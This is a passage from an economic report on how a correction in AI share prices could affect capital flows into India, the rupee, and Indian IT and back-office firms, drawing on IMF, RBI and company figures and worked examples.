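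One very successful developer would not disprove this, because some of its growth might be business taken from competitors. But competition may not stay so fierce. Weaker companies may drop out or merge, and lower prices may attract so many new users that the survivors earn good profits. Gopinath's argument is more convincing about the industry as a whole, which has borrowed the money, than about any particular company.

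The Bank of England raised similar concerns in July. Its stability report cited increased borrowing in share markets and the growing number of bonds that large AI companies were issuing, according to Colliander. This adds some weight to the IMF's warning, but less than a fully independent finding would, because both institutions study the same companies and markets.

Agreement about the danger does not show when prices might fall. Kurtenbach reports that the IMF's growth forecast assumes the boom in AI demand will moderate, which is a milder outcome than a crash. High prices can also last. In October 2025, the IMF's models already showed share prices well above what fundamentals justified, according to *IMF warns of elevated financial stability risks amid asset overvaluation, rising debt* (Moneim, 2025), and a year later the IMF was still warning of a correction. Gopinath goes further and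 says she personally expects one, but she thinks it is "impossible to tell" when it will happen.

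## Would a fall in AI shares drive money out of India or into it?

It could do either. If the fall were mostly limited to AI shares, some investors leaving them would probably buy Indian shares instead. That seems to have happened in November 2026, when foreign investors bought a record amount of Indian shares after a modest sell-off in AI. If investors rushed to sell all kinds of assets for cash, foreigners would probably sell Indian shares and bonds too, and the rupee would weaken.

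### Selling to raise cash

Investors who lose money on AI shares can have good reasons to sell Indian shares even if nothing has gone wrong in India. Frightened investors want fewer risky assets, and most consider emerging markets risky. A fund whose clients want their money back has to sell something to pay them, and a hedge fund facing a margin call may have only days to find the cash. Shares in big Indian banks are easy to sell, which makes them a useful source of cash at such times.

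Heavy selling also weakens the rupee, which adds to the losses of foreigners who still hold Indian shares. The rupee traded at about 92.80 to the dollar in early December 2026, and its record low, in May, was 96.96. A return to that low would cost a foreign fund 4.3% in dollars even if its Indian shares kept their price in rupees. Fearing such losses, more foreigners can decide to sell, which can weaken the rupee further.

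Indian investors can limit the fall in share prices by buying what foreigners sell. Their purchases support the rupee much less, because they pay in rupees and the foreign sellers still want dollars. Those dollars have to come from exporters, other foreign investors or the reserves of the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank.

Money in bonds and loans can leave quickly too. In April the IMF noted that investors in emerging markets were favouring short-term debt and carry trades over direct investment (Asoodani, 2026, *IMF flags rising global financial stability risks*). In a carry trade, an investor borrows in a country with low interest rates and lends in one with higher rates. The profit can vanish if the second country's currency falls, so these investors tend to leave at the first sign of trouble.

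### Malhotra's case for inflows

Sanjay Malhotra, the governor of the RBI, argued the opposite at a conference in New Delhi on 3 October. He said a correction in AI valuations in advanced countries "may have a positive impact in terms of capital inflows", as quoted in IANS's *India well placed amid global AI risks, strong fundamentals offer resilience* (2026).

Equity fund managers can't hold their clients' money in cash for long. After an AI correction, they would look to move it into companies whose profits don't depend on AI, a shift investors call a rotation. India has many such companies, including banks, telecoms operators and makers of consumer goods. It has few makers of AI hardware, whereas chipmakers dominate the stock exchanges of South Korea and Taiwan.

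Malhotra added that Indian share prices had already fallen from high levels in an orderly way. In August he had blamed the year's outflows on relative valuations rather than structural faults in the economy, according to ANI's *RBI Governor* (2026). If foreigners left because Indian shares looked expensive, lower prices would give them a reason to return.

In the same speech, he also said that India remained vulnerable to shocks through capital flows, commodity prices and global financial conditions. The RBI's stability report of December 2025 had warned that high share prices around the world raised the risk of a sharp correction, according to BasisPoint Insight's *Global Financial System Faces Valuation and Debt Risks, RBI Governor Malhotra Says* (2025). A central bank governor also has reason to sound calm, since publicly predicting outflows could help cause them, so his view is weaker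 evidence than the reasoning behind it.

However, when an investor sells an AI share, another investor pays for it, so a fall in AI shares does not free up money equal to the loss. The lower price also makes everyone who still holds the shares poorer. India gains only if investors want to put a larger part of their wealth there, and the increase is large enough to outweigh the fall in that wealth.

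### A worked example

Suppose a fund holds 80 in AI shares and 20 in Indian shares. AI shares then fall by 30% while Indian shares keep their price, so the AI holding drops to 56 and the whole fund to 76. The fund's next step depends on its target for India and on whether its clients withdraw money.

| Fund's response | Size of fund | Indian shares afterwards | Trade in Indian shares |
|---|---|---|---|
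| Makes no trades | 76 | 20 | None |
| Keeps India at 20% | 76 | 15.2 | Sells 4.8 |
| Keeps India at 20%; clients withdraw 10% | 68.4 | 13.7 | Sells 6.3 |
| Raises India to 30% | 76 | 22.8 | Buys 2.8 |
| Raises India to 30%; clients withdraw 10% | 68.4 | 20.5 | Buys 0.5 |

If the fund makes no trades, India's share of it rises from 20% to 26.3% because the rest has shrunk. The manager will therefore buy more in India only if the target for India is above 26.3%. A manager who became slightly keener on India and raised the target to 25% would still sell 1.0. If clients also withdrew a tenth of the fund, the manager would buy only if the target were above 29.2%.

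A fund that tracks a market index usually doesn't need to rebalance when AI shares fall, because most indexes weight companies by market value and the shares' weight in the index therefore falls too. It sells only when clients withdraw money. If they withdrew 10%, it would have to sell a tenth of everything, including 2 of its 20 in Indian shares, whatever its manager thought of India.

So foreigners could become more optimistic about India and still sell Indian shares. Malhotra's argument holds only if what they want to own changes considerably and withdrawals are few enough for that change to matter.

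### The IMF's evidence on nonbank investors

IMF staff studied how fear affects these flows in a chapter of the April 2026 *Global Financial Stability Report*, focusing on nonbank investors such as investment funds, hedge funds, insurers and pension funds. The IMF says these investors hold 80% of the emerging-market debt securities that foreigners own, double their share two decades ago.

The staff measured fear with the VIX, an index that uses option prices to estimate how much investors expect American shares to swing in the near future. It rises when investors are nervous, and its historical average is about 20.

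Fendoglu, Khadarina and colleagues (2026), in *Online Annex—Capital Flows to Emerging Markets*, explain the method. They took quarterly flows into 20 major emerging markets, including India, from 2003 to early 2025, and estimated an equation of this form:

flow = β × VIX + γ × VIX (from mid-2009 only) + country-year effect + error

The flow is the net amount that foreigners put into a country's shares or bonds in a quarter, relative to its GDP in the previous quarter. β measures how flows moved with the VIX up to early 2009, and β + γ measures how they have moved since. The country-year effect controls for anything particular to one country in one year, such as a boom or an election. The estimates therefore come from comparing quarters when the VIX was high with quarters when it was low in the same year.

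When the VIX rises by 7 points, roughly as it did in early 2022 while the US central bank was raising interest rates, flows into emerging-market bonds fall on average by about 1% of quarterly GDP, and flows into shares by only about 0.1%.

The IMF published no separate estimate of these effects for India. India's quarterly GDP is roughly $1 trillion, so if the averages applied there, they would mean about $10 billion less for Indian bonds and $1 billion less for Indian shares. This conversion is crude, and India has not followed the average pattern lately. By early June, foreigners had withdrawn a net $13.7 billion from Indian markets in FY27, mostly from shares, according to Business Today's *RBI Gov Sanjay Malhotra has a few tricks up his sleeve* (2026).

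Outflows from Indian shares have thus been several times larger than the average effect the IMF attributes to fear. This may be partly because an average over 20 countries describes India poorly. But the gap also suggests that foreigners decide whether to buy Indian shares largely on other grounds, such as price and expected profits, so the rotation Malhotra described remains possible.

The staff also examined the holdings of about 7,000 institutions and 4,000 mutual funds from 2010 to 2025. They compared foreign and local owners of the same issuer's securities at the same time, so that bad news about the issuer would affect both groups. After a 7-point rise in the VIX, foreigners cut their emerging-market holdings by 0.6 percentage points more than locals did. That is about a third of the decline in foreigners' holdings at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic.

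Investors differed considerably:

- Hedge funds cut their holdings the most, followed by mutual funds. Borrowing probably explains some of the difference.
- Insurers and pension funds hardly changed theirs on average. They seldom face sudden withdrawals.
- Index-tracking funds and exchange-traded funds (whose units investors trade like shares) reacted more than actively managed funds. They tend to pass withdrawals straight on as sales, while active funds with institutional clients seem to meet many of them by other means.

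When institutions sold emerging-market assets, they tended to move from corporate bonds to shares and from foreign-currency assets to local-currency ones. This result is mildly encouraging for Indian shares, but less encouraging for Indian companies that borrow in dollars.

The size of the shock also matters. Flows into bonds barely respond to the VIX while it is below its average of about 20, but react strongly at higher levels. They also react more in countries with weak institutions, low reserves or high public debt. India has ample reserves but fairly high public debt for an emerging economy, so it isn't clearly among the less sensitive countries.

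Growth is most at risk in countries that rely on the most easily frightened investors. When the VIX rises by 7 points, their bad-case growth for the next quarter worsens by 6 percentage points more, at an annual rate, than that of the comparison group. The bad case is the 10th percentile, meaning that nine out of ten outcomes would be better. The estimate is a difference between two groups of countries, and the chapter does not place India in either, so it does not imply that India's 7% growth would fall to 1%.

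The chapter's only figure for India concerns private credit, which is lending by investment funds instead of banks. These funds manage $50 billion to $100 billion in emerging markets, about half of it in India. Global managers typically lend in dollars or another major currency, so if the rupee falls by 5%, an Indian borrower that earns rupees needs about 5% more rupees to repay the same loan. Indian managers lend in rupees, so their borrowers don't face this risk.

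These findings are difficult to apply to an AI correction because the VIX rises in every kind of scare, including pandemics and jumps in interest rates. In most of these, investors had no particular reason to prefer India. The period studied also begins in 2003, so it misses the collapse of internet shares, which is probably the nearest precedent. The chapter is good evidence of what foreign investors do when they are frightened in general, but weaker evidence of what they do when they lose confidence in one industry that India mostly lacks.

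### Oil, reserves and the rupee

Expensive oil would make an outflow harder to absorb. India buys most of its oil abroad and pays in dollars, which adds to its current account deficit. It has to cover that deficit with foreign loans and investment, unless the RBI draws on its reserves. If India imports about 1.8 billion barrels a year, each $10 rise in the price of a barrel adds $18 billion to its annual bill, slightly more than foreigners put into Indian shares in their record month.

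A fall in AI shares could therefore cut off dollars just when India needs more of them. The rupee would weaken, and oil would cost still more in rupees, which would push up inflation. The RBI could raise interest rates, which helps keep foreign lenders in the country but makes borrowing more expensive for Indian households and firms. It could also sell some of its dollars, or let the rupee fall and accept the inflation.

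The RBI has enough reserves to slow a fall in the rupee for some time by selling dollars, though it could not prevent one if investors were determined to leave. In *Indian financial markets*, a speech he gave in May, Malhotra said reserves covered 11 months of imports. A common rule of thumb is at least three months. He also called the current account deficit sustainable, saying that expensive energy would widen it but new trade agreements should offset some of the increase.

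Two things might ease the strain. A severe correction would slow the world economy and could bring the oil price down, although much of the current price is due to the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, which weaker demand would not end. India is also a net importer of AI hardware, so it would spend fewer dollars on servers and chips if companies postponed their Indian data centres.

Oil affected Indian markets even in a good month. Rising crude prices contributed to a fall in Indian shares in the last full week of November, according to IANS's *FII inflows in Indian markets reach Rs 1,29,579 crore in November* (2026). (A crore is 10 million, and "FII" stands for foreign institutional investors.) The next week, oil prices fell and the rupee strengthened. IANS's *FPIs remain net buyers of Rs 6,645 crore on weekly basis* (2026) attributes the rupee's rise to cheaper oil, renewed foreign buying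 and a larger-than-expected RBI interest rate rise.

### The sell-off of October and November 2026

AI shares fell in the United States, South Korea, Taiwan and Japan in the autumn of 2026, as investors worried about companies' debt and their spending on data centres. The seven largest American technology companies together owed $578 billion by the middle of the year, nearly 45% more than in 2025, according to the research arm of the State Bank of India, cited in *Global sell-off in AI stocks over ROI concerns puts Indian IT companies* (Dhruvaraj, 2026).

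Indian shares did comparatively well. Dhruvaraj reports calculations by the investment bank Goldman Sachs, which compared several groups of shares in October:

- Indian IT services shares beat the Nifty, an index of 50 large Indian companies, by 14 percentage points.
- "AI-enabler" shares lagged the Nifty by 6 points. In the first nine months of the year they had beaten it by 76.
- Indian shares as a whole beat those of the Asia-Pacific region, excluding Japan, by 7 points.

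These figures are all relative. A share can beat an index by falling less than the index does, so the figures do not prove that anyone made money.

Foreigners' purchases and sales are a more direct test. The table combines figures from IANS's *FPIs return to Dalal Street, invest Rs 53,739 crore in November* (2026), IANS's *FPI inflows into Indian equities turn positive for 1st time in FY27* (2026) and Free Press Journal's *FPIs Pump ₹12,733 Crore Into Indian Equities In December* (2026). "FPI" means foreign portfolio investor. Dollar amounts are approximate, at 94 rupees to the dollar.

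| Period in 2026 | Net foreign purchases of Indian shares, Rs billion | $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| September | −359 | −3.8 |
| October | −348 | −3.7 |
| November | +1,560 | +16.6 |
| First four trading days of December | +127 | +1.4 |

November's inflow, the largest on record, shows that a fall in AI shares does not always drain money from India. It equalled about half of what foreigners had withdrawn in the previous ten months, and a third of it arrived in the first six trading sessions. By 1 December it had made net foreign purchases for FY27 slightly positive for the first time. The rupee strengthened to 92.99 to the dollar and was Asia's best-performing currency that month, according to IANS's *Nearly 50 pc of FII money which left Indian markets* (2026).

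October is harder to explain, because foreigners withdrew almost as much as in September even though Indian IT shares were already beating the market. IANS dates the start of the strong buying to 16 October, the day after Japan's Nikkei index fell by nearly 5%. If that is right, foreigners sold heavily in the first half of the month and began to return once the trouble in AI shares was obvious. The timing fits Malhotra's argument, but it also means foreign money does not explain all of the rise in IT shares relative to the market. Either Indian buyers must have contributed or foreigners must have switched to IT from other Indian shares.

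When foreigners returned in the first half of November, they put most of their money into financial services, followed by telecoms, cars and then IT (Lukka, 2026, *FPIs Pour Rs 84K Cr In Nov First Half*). Reports that investors were turning to Indian IT were true, but foreigners mostly bought banks, whose profits depend on the Indian economy and have little to do with AI.

Those who did buy IT shares may still have been optimistic about AI. Dhruvaraj quotes the brokerage Anand Rathi, which argues that Indian IT firms can earn money by helping businesses install AI without paying for data centres themselves. An investor who accepts this expects AI to succeed but thinks the companies building it are overpriced. The IT firms' earnings would still depend on whether clients budget for this work.

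Analysts attributed November's inflow mainly to weak AI shares and strong growth in Indian companies' profits. The profit growth could have attracted foreigners even if AI shares had not weakened. *FPI Buying Hits Record ₹1.13 Lakh Crore In November* (Yadav, 2026) also cites demand for bank shares and a strengthening rupee. The rupee's rise is both a cause and partly a result of the inflow, since foreigners need rupees to buy Indian shares.

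Government policy may have helped too. In June Malhotra said he expected measures by the RBI and the government to bring in more capital, and that there was no plan to restrict outflows, according to The Pioneer's *India's economic situation strong, RBI Governor Sanjay Malhotra says* (2026). By August the authorities were also letting foreign portfolio investors do more, including in insurance. Such measures can take months to work, so the November timing of some of the inflows may have been a coincidence.

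The earlier part of the year gives some support to the idea that investors move money between AI shares and India. Foreigners took about Rs 2.95 trillion out of Indian shares between January and October, mostly while AI shares were soaring, and came back when AI shares weakened. But the outflow also coincided with a war that raised India's oil bill, so again AI was not the only possible cause.

A better test would compare India with other countries that have little AI industry. If money leaving AI shares was the main cause, markets such as Indonesia's should also have received some of it in November, even without India's profits or policy changes. If only India did, the causes were probably specific to India. In the press reports, the brokers who explained the inflow did not make this comparison. On the available evidence, money moving out of AI shares probably accounts for a good part of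 the inflow, but nobody has shown how much.

The buying has since slowed. Foreigners' net purchases fell from Rs 326 billion in the week to 20 November to Rs 176 billion the next week and Rs 66 billion the week after, according to the exchanges' provisional figures. Foreigners were net sellers on 3 and 4 December, the week the RBI raised rates. Business Standard's *Record FPI buying may leave Dec flows muted; correction likely* (2026) notes that December's flows were lower than November's in seven of the ten years to 2025. That pattern adds little, because a weaker month would usually follow a record one anyway.

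Indian institutions sold a net Rs 555 billion of shares in November up to the 27th, while foreigners bought Rs 1,296 billion on the same provisional measure. Selling to foreigners left the institutions with cash to buy shares if foreigners later sell. Such buying would support share prices more than the rupee.

### From a mild fall to a severe one

Foreigners bought Indian shares on a large scale during the autumn fall in AI shares, so the simplest version of the warning, that any such fall drives money out of India, is wrong. The episode is only one case, but it is a fair guide to another fall of similar size if Indian profits are still growing.

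A small fall in AI shares that does little harm is a poor guide to one several times larger, which could be very damaging because investors' behaviour may change as losses grow. An investor who has lost 5% can look for better shares, but one who has lost 40% with borrowed money may have to sell to repay the lender. Consistent with this, the IMF found that flows into bonds hardly react to the VIX when it is low but react strongly when it is high.

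The borrowing and circular deals that Vamvakidis and Wu describe could move markets from one end of the range to the other. In the worked example, they would mean larger withdrawals and less freedom to raise the target for India.

November's inflow may have made India more exposed to a severe fall in AI shares. Foreigners now own more Indian shares than they did in October, and many of their recent purchases were shares in large banks, which are easy to sell. A fund that needs cash may prefer to sell shares that have held their value over AI shares that have already collapsed, even if it bought the Indian shares to avoid losses on AI.

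Money could also leave India first and come back later. Foreigners might sell in the first weeks of a crash to raise cash, then return over the following months because Indian shares were cheap and AI no longer looked attractive. Malhotra's argument would then hold for the year as a whole, but not for the worst month. That might not matter much to a long-term shareholder, but an Indian company that had to repay a dollar loan in the worst month would have to buy dollars at the exchange rate of the time.

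## How would a fall in AI shares reach Indian IT and back-office firms?

A fall in AI shares would reach Indian IT and back-office firms mainly through their clients' budgets. If the fall made American companies poorer or more cautious, they would spend less on technology, and Indian firms would sell fewer hours at lower prices. The Indian firms' profits would fall by a larger percentage than their sales. The harm to India's economy would probably be modest, unless the fall also caused a serious recession in the United States.

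### From share prices to client budgets

A fall in AI shares would affect most clients only indirectly. Households that own the shares would spend less, so retailers, airlines and carmakers would sell less. Companies that had planned to raise money would have to pay more for it and might postpone some investment. Banks would earn less from trading and from arranging deals, and some would lose money on loans to AI companies.

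A client under this kind of pressure usually cuts discretionary technology spending first, meaning new projects it can postpone, such as a redesigned shopping app. It can't so easily stop maintaining its payment system. Back-office work falls between the two. An airline that sells fewer tickets gets fewer calls, but an insurer still has to process claims.

Clients would then delay signing new contracts, remove people from existing projects and ask for discounts at renewal. Many American companies set budgets for the calendar year, so a correction in the autumn might have little effect on an Indian contractor's sales until the following spring. The contractor would respond by hiring fewer graduates.

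Infosys faced similarly weak demand in 2026, though not because of a correction. *Infosys cuts FY27 revenue growth guidance to 1-2%, Q2 profit rises 6%* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports that the company cut its forecast of FY27 sales growth from 1.5–3% to 1–2% in constant currency, which leaves out the effect of exchange rates. The chief financial officer, Jayesh Sanghrajka, blamed lower volumes, pressure on prices, and disappointing discretionary spending by retailers and high-tech companies. July–September sales to retailers fell by 7.7% from a year earlier, and sales to high-tech clients fell by 17.3%. Sales in North America fell by 1.5%, while those in Europe rose by 4.6%.

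That quarter ended before the autumn sell-off, and AI shares had soared for most of the year, so American clients were spending less with Infosys during an AI boom. A year earlier, Suresh and Ishwarbharath B (2025) reported in *India's TCS beats quarterly revenue estimates, sees better growth in H2* that an analyst at Centrum Broking expected Indian IT to recover slowly if there were no more tariff surprises. Infosys saw no such recovery in North America.

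Clients' budgets depend on much besides AI share prices, so the link between the two is weaker than it looks. Share prices might still affect budgets more in a crash than in a boom. A retailer has no reason to spend more on software because a few chipmakers have become more valuable, but it could spend less if a crash frightens its customers.

### American, banking and technology clients

The United States bought 54.1% of India's software exports in FY26, or $119.7 billion out of $221.4 billion, according to the RBI's annual survey of exporters, as reported in Business Standard's *India's software services exports rise 8.2% to $221.4 bn in FY26* (2026). Britain bought 15.4%, the rest of Europe about 16%, and Asia 6.3%. The survey total is higher than the $203.7 billion recorded in the balance of payments. The gap is probably explained by the work that Indian firms' staff did at clients' sites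 abroad, which came to a similar amount, $18.4 billion.

This dependence on the United States isn't falling. The American share of exports dropped to 52.9% in FY25, when exports to Europe grew almost three times as fast as those to the United States, according to the Reserve Bank of India's previous survey. In FY26 the share returned to its FY24 level.

Official export data don't show clients' industries, but company results give some idea. Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the largest Indian contractor, earned 32.2% of its revenue from banks, insurers and other financial companies in July–September 2025, according to INDmoney's *TCS Q2 FY26 Results*. Technology and services companies supplied 8.5%, and communication and media companies 5.9%. Rediff's *TCS Q2 Results* gives a higher figure for the financial segment, equal to about 39% of revenue. The figures probably differ because INDmoney's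 breakdown has a separate category for regional markets, which may include some banks.

Banks' spending therefore matters more to TCS than AI companies' spending. Even on the lower figure, a 5% cut by financial clients would reduce its revenue by 1.6%. Technology and services clients, many of which have little to do with AI, would have to cut their spending by almost a fifth to have the same effect. TCS's new business has a similar mix. Of the $10 billion in contracts it signed that quarter, financial clients accounted for $3.2 billion and North America for $4.3 billion, according to Tata Consultancy Services (2025).

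The failure of a single AI company would probably do little direct harm to a large contractor. Infosys (2026) told the stock exchange that its five biggest clients supplied 12.8% of its revenue in the last quarter of 2025, and its 25 biggest supplied 35%. Losing one of the top five would cost it about 2.6% of revenue on average. But having many clients offers little protection if most of them are American and cut their budgets at the same time.

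Contractors also sell AI work. Infosys attributes 10.5% of its revenue to AI, and that revenue grew by 29% in one quarter. If a correction led clients to doubt that AI was worth the money, they might cancel these projects early on, and Infosys would lose its fastest-growing business. But a glut of data centres would make computing cheaper, and some clients might then start projects they couldn't afford before.

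### Why profits would fall faster than sales

A contractor can't quickly cut salaries and rent, so most of any lost revenue comes out of profit. For example, suppose a firm has revenue of 100, including 60 from the United States, and costs of 80. If its American clients cut their spending by 5% and its costs stay the same, its revenue falls by 3 and its profit falls from 20 to 17, a drop of 15%.

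If costs don't change, the percentage fall in profit equals the percentage fall in revenue divided by the profit margin, here 3% divided by 0.20, or 15%. A firm with a 10% margin would lose 30% of its profit from the same fall in revenue. The invented firm's 20% margin is close to the 21% operating margin Infosys reported for July–September 2026.

The result depends considerably on what else happens. Each of the last four rows below adds one change to the basic case of a 5% cut. The exchange-rate rows assume that the firm earns only foreign currency and spends only rupees.

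| Case | Revenue | Costs | Profit | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 100 | 80 | 20 | – |
| US clients spend 5% less | 97 | 80 | 17 | −15% |
| The firm also saves 2 in costs | 97 | 78 | 19 | −5% |
| US clients also get 3% off what they still buy | 95.3 | 80 | 15.3 | −24% |
| The dollar also buys 3% more rupees | 99.9 | 80 | 19.9 | −0.5% |
| The dollar also buys 3% fewer rupees | 94.1 | 80 | 14.1 | −30% |

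The exchange rate can matter as much as the lost sales. In July–September 2026, Infosys's revenue grew by only 1.5% in constant currency but by 10.7% in rupees, mostly because the rupee had weakened. If a correction drove foreign investors out of India, the weaker rupee would protect IT firms' profits. If it brought foreign money in, as seems to have happened in November, the stronger rupee would add to their losses. A correction could therefore be good for Indian shares in general but bad for IT shares. The effect would be smaller than in the table, because real firms have some foreign costs and hedge against currency movements.

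Firms can also cut costs more easily over time. *How India's IT sector is facing up to the AI threat* (Singh, 2026) puts staff at 60–70% of the sector's costs. To save 3, the firm in the example would need about 6% fewer staff. At Infosys, 12.7% of employees left over the past year, so a firm with similar turnover could make that cut in about six months just by not replacing people who leave. The 15% fall in profit is therefore a fair estimate for the first few months, but too high for the second year. By then, much of the loss would have fallen on graduates who couldn't find jobs.

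Hiring was weak even before the autumn. Singh reports that the five largest IT firms together added a net 17 employees in the first nine months of FY26. Infosys did add 4,480 people in July–September 2026, and it plans to hire about 20,000 graduates in FY27. But firms that are barely adding staff have few planned jobs to cancel, so a fall in demand could soon shrink their workforce.

Whether a 5% cut is realistic depends on the size of the correction. The IMF's scenario, in which AI investment unwinds by 2028, lowers global investment by up to 1.3 percentage points. If American clients cut their spending with Indian firms by 1.3%, the firm in the example would lose only about 4% of its profit. A 5% cut fits better with the larger correction Gopinath has in mind, in which American growth stops.

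### After the 2000–02 crash and the 2008 crisis

India's software exports kept growing through the last two big American downturns, though more slowly. Exports rose by more than 50% in FY01, as internet shares began to collapse, according to India's balance-of-payments records. Growth then slowed to roughly 20% in FY02 and recovered to about 25% in FY03.

The 2008 crisis did more lasting damage to growth. Exports had been rising by around 30% a year, but they grew by about 15% in FY09 and 7% in FY10, when they reached about $50 billion. Some contractors recovered quickly. Infosys's dollar revenue grew by only about 3% in FY10 but by about a quarter in FY11. The sector as a whole never returned to its earlier pace. Exports reached $77.3 billion in FY18, according to Business Standard, which works out at growth of less than 6% a year from FY10. Part of this slowdown was natural, because large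 industries rarely grow as fast as small ones.

The 2008 crisis caused a deep American recession and hit banks, the sector's most important clients, yet exports did not fall in either year. An AI correction that left most banks intact should be easier for these firms to survive.

However, the sector was growing very fast when both downturns began. The 2008 crisis cut export growth by more than 20 percentage points in two years, but growth stayed positive because it had started at around 30%. The ten largest listed firms grew by only 3.6% in FY26, so a slowdown a quarter as large as the one in 2008 would make them shrink.

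### Would clients that need to save money outsource more?

Indian firms have often argued that hard times abroad can bring them work, because clients can save money by sending work to India. In a hypothetical example, an American bank spends 100 a year on technology, with 80 going to its own staff and 20 to an Indian contractor that does the same work at half the cost. If the bank has to save 10 and cuts everything by a tenth, the contractor's revenue falls from 20 to 18. If it instead moves work that costs 20 at home to the contractor, it saves the same 10 but pays the contractor 10 more, raising the contractor's revenue to 30.

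Outsourcing costs a bank money before it saves any, because the bank has to choose a contractor, pay severance to its own staff and teach the new team how its systems work. In a panic, it is easier to cancel a project. So Indian firms would probably lose sales for some months and regain them later, roughly as Infosys did in FY10 and FY11.

The continued growth after 2000 supports the argument less than it seems to, because many companies had barely tried outsourcing to India and would probably have sent more work there even without a crash. American companies have now had more than 20 years to move the work that was easy to move. Some also hope to save money by giving work to AI instead of to an Indian contractor.

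The last few years are a better guide to how current clients behave. IANS's *India's IT services sector growth to remain muted in 2 fiscals* (2026) describes a four-year slowdown, which weak discretionary spending and AI are now deepening. The growth of listed IT companies had slowed to 4% by FY25 and 1.6% in July–September 2025, according to the investment bank Jefferies, which Singh quotes. If careful clients had been sending more work to contractors, these companies should have grown faster.

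More work moved to India over this period, but much of it did not go to the largest listed IT companies. Software exports grew by 15.3% a year in the five years to FY26, about twice as fast as the combined sales of the ten largest, by Business Standard's calculation. The growth of global capability centres, which multinationals own, probably explains a good part of the gap. In the years around the 2008 crisis, by contrast, the ten companies' sales rose from 45.5% of software exports in FY06 to 58.8% in FY14. Cost-cutting after a fall in AI shares might therefore create jobs in India without much benefit to large listed companies such as Infosys or their shareholders.

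Contractors may still win some of this work. In July–September 2026, Infosys complained of low volumes but signed large contracts worth $5.2 billion, of which 62% was new business. This could mean that clients were dropping small projects while signing long contracts to reduce their costs. But clients also sign large contracts for other reasons, and a single deal of more than $2 billion accounted for much of the total.

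On balance, the argument gives good reason to expect a recovery after a correction, but little reason to think contractors would avoid the correction itself.

### What it would mean for the Indian economy

India imports far more goods than it exports, and services exports pay for much of the difference. In FY26 the goods deficit was $337.3 billion and the services surplus was $216.6 billion, or 64% of the goods deficit, according to the Reserve Bank of India's *Developments in India’s Balance of Payments during the Fourth Quarter* (2026). Money sent home by Indians working abroad, the main part of "transfers" in the table, more than covered the rest. India still ran a small overall deficit because it paid foreigners $48.2 billion more in investment and other primary income than it received.

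| India's current account, $ billion | FY25 | FY26 |
|---|---|---|
| Goods | −286.9 | −337.3 |
| Services | +188.8 | +216.6 |
| Investment and other primary income | −48.3 | −48.2 |
| Transfers | +123.5 | +143.6 |
| Balance | −22.9 | −25.2 |

Software accounts for just under half of India's services exports. It brought in $203.7 billion, more than the $173.9 billion India spent on imported oil and oil products.

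The balance has worsened since then. The goods deficit rose to 9.47% of GDP ($86.1 billion) in April–June 2026, from 6.83% a year earlier, according to Business Standard's *Datanomics* (2026). In July–September the current account deficit was $19.2 billion, or 2% of GDP, according to Business Standard's *India's current account deficit at $19.2 bn in Sept quarter* (2026). Nageswaran, the government's chief economic adviser, calls pressure on the balance of payments a near-constant challenge.

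The services surplus grew from $50.9 billion to $53.9 billion over the year, so services were not the cause. Net payments of investment income to foreigners rose by $4.7 billion. Growth in services exports slowed from 13.7% in August to 7.2% in September (webindia123, *India's services exports rise 7.2% to USD 39.3 billion in September*, 2026), but one month is too short to show a trend.

If American clients cut their spending by 5%, India would lose about $6 billion a year in software exports. That would have raised the FY26 current account deficit from 0.6% of GDP to about 0.75%. India loses as much when the price of oil rises by a little over $3 a barrel. Even if software exports to the whole world fell by a tenth, which didn't happen in 2008, the deficit would be a little over 1% of GDP, well below its level in the latest quarter. The loss would matter more if foreign investors were also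 leaving, because India would then have trouble financing even a moderate deficit.

The effect on growth would be similarly small. Six billion dollars is about 0.15% of India's GDP. If every dollar of lost exports led to another dollar of lost spending within India, the total loss would be about 0.3% of GDP, which would reduce growth from 7% to 6.7%.

The losses would be much easier to see in cities such as Bengaluru, Hyderabad and Gurugram, where many of the sector's roughly six million employees live. These employees earn well by Indian standards, and their salaries support local builders, car dealers, restaurants, drivers and domestic workers. Employees who fear for their jobs may put off buying a flat, so local spending could weaken even if the sector's headcount stayed the same.

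## Is AI itself taking work from Indian IT and back-office firms?

AI is probably taking work from Indian IT and back-office firms, but so far it seems to have slowed hiring and lowered prices more than it has reduced the sector's total sales. Two large studies of job listings found weaker demand for people to do work that AI can do. Revenue from everything except AI services is shrinking slightly at two of the big contractors. Weak demand from clients could explain part of both findings, and nobody has cleanly separated its effect from AI's.

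### A danger that grows if AI succeeds

Unlike a market correction, automation can hurt Indian firms while their clients prosper, and it hurts them more the better AI works. The two dangers partly offset each other, because one of the likelier causes of a correction is AI that falls short of expectations. Investors seem to have agreed in 2026. Indian IT shares slumped while AI shares soared, then beat the rest of the Indian market in October, when AI shares fell.

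The offset fails if AI works well but its suppliers earn too little, as Gopinath fears. AI shares would then fall, and American companies would trim their budgets, reducing Indian firms' sales. Indian firms would also lose sales to automation, because the price war between AI developers would have made it cheaper for American companies to automate work they buy from India. But if investors had been subsidising cheap AI and then stopped, the surviving developers could raise their prices, and Indian programmers would look like better value again.

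A recession could also bring automation forward, because companies that try out AI in good years may wait for a bad one to cut staff and contracts. The IMF's October outlook for Asia describes three paths for AI's effects on jobs, according to Lee (2026) in *IMF 아시아 AI 일자리 보고서* ("IMF report on AI and jobs in Asia"), an article on the Korean site Prism Agenda. One is slow, with many constraints on AI's use, another is more disruptive, and in the third the effects appear all at once in the next downturn. Lee considers the third path the most realistic.

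### What AI can do of the sector's work

A client can send a job to Bengaluru if people can describe it in writing, do it on a computer and deliver it over a network. AI needs much the same conditions, so work that was easy to move abroad is also easier to automate.

Generative AI can now transcribe calls, answer routine queries, classify records, reconcile accounts and write simple code, according to Policy Circle's *India’s outsourcing industry threatened by AI boom*. This list understates its coding ability, since by 2026 AI could complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day. It can also write tests for a program, run them and trace the failures.

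Maintenance is harder to hand over completely to AI. Many banks run old, poorly documented systems, and a bad repair can stop payments. AI can read the old code and suggest a repair, but the bank will want somebody to check it and take responsibility. Similarly, in call centres, AI can tell a customer when a parcel will arrive, but a person deals with the customer who says it never came. In accounts, software matches most payments to invoices and staff investigate the rest.

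Some human work remains in each case, but it takes fewer hours and usually requires more experience. The sector's clients may also automate sooner than Indian companies. Policy Circle points out that multinationals already have cloud systems and usable data, while a domestic firm with fragmented systems may take longer.

### Selling fewer hours

A contractor that bills by the hour loses revenue when its staff work faster. The invented contractor from the start of the report charges $35 an hour and spends $25. A client buys 1,000 hours of software testing from it. AI then reduces the hours needed by 30%, and the contractor pays $1,000 for AI tools.

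| Case | Hours | Revenue | Costs | Profit |
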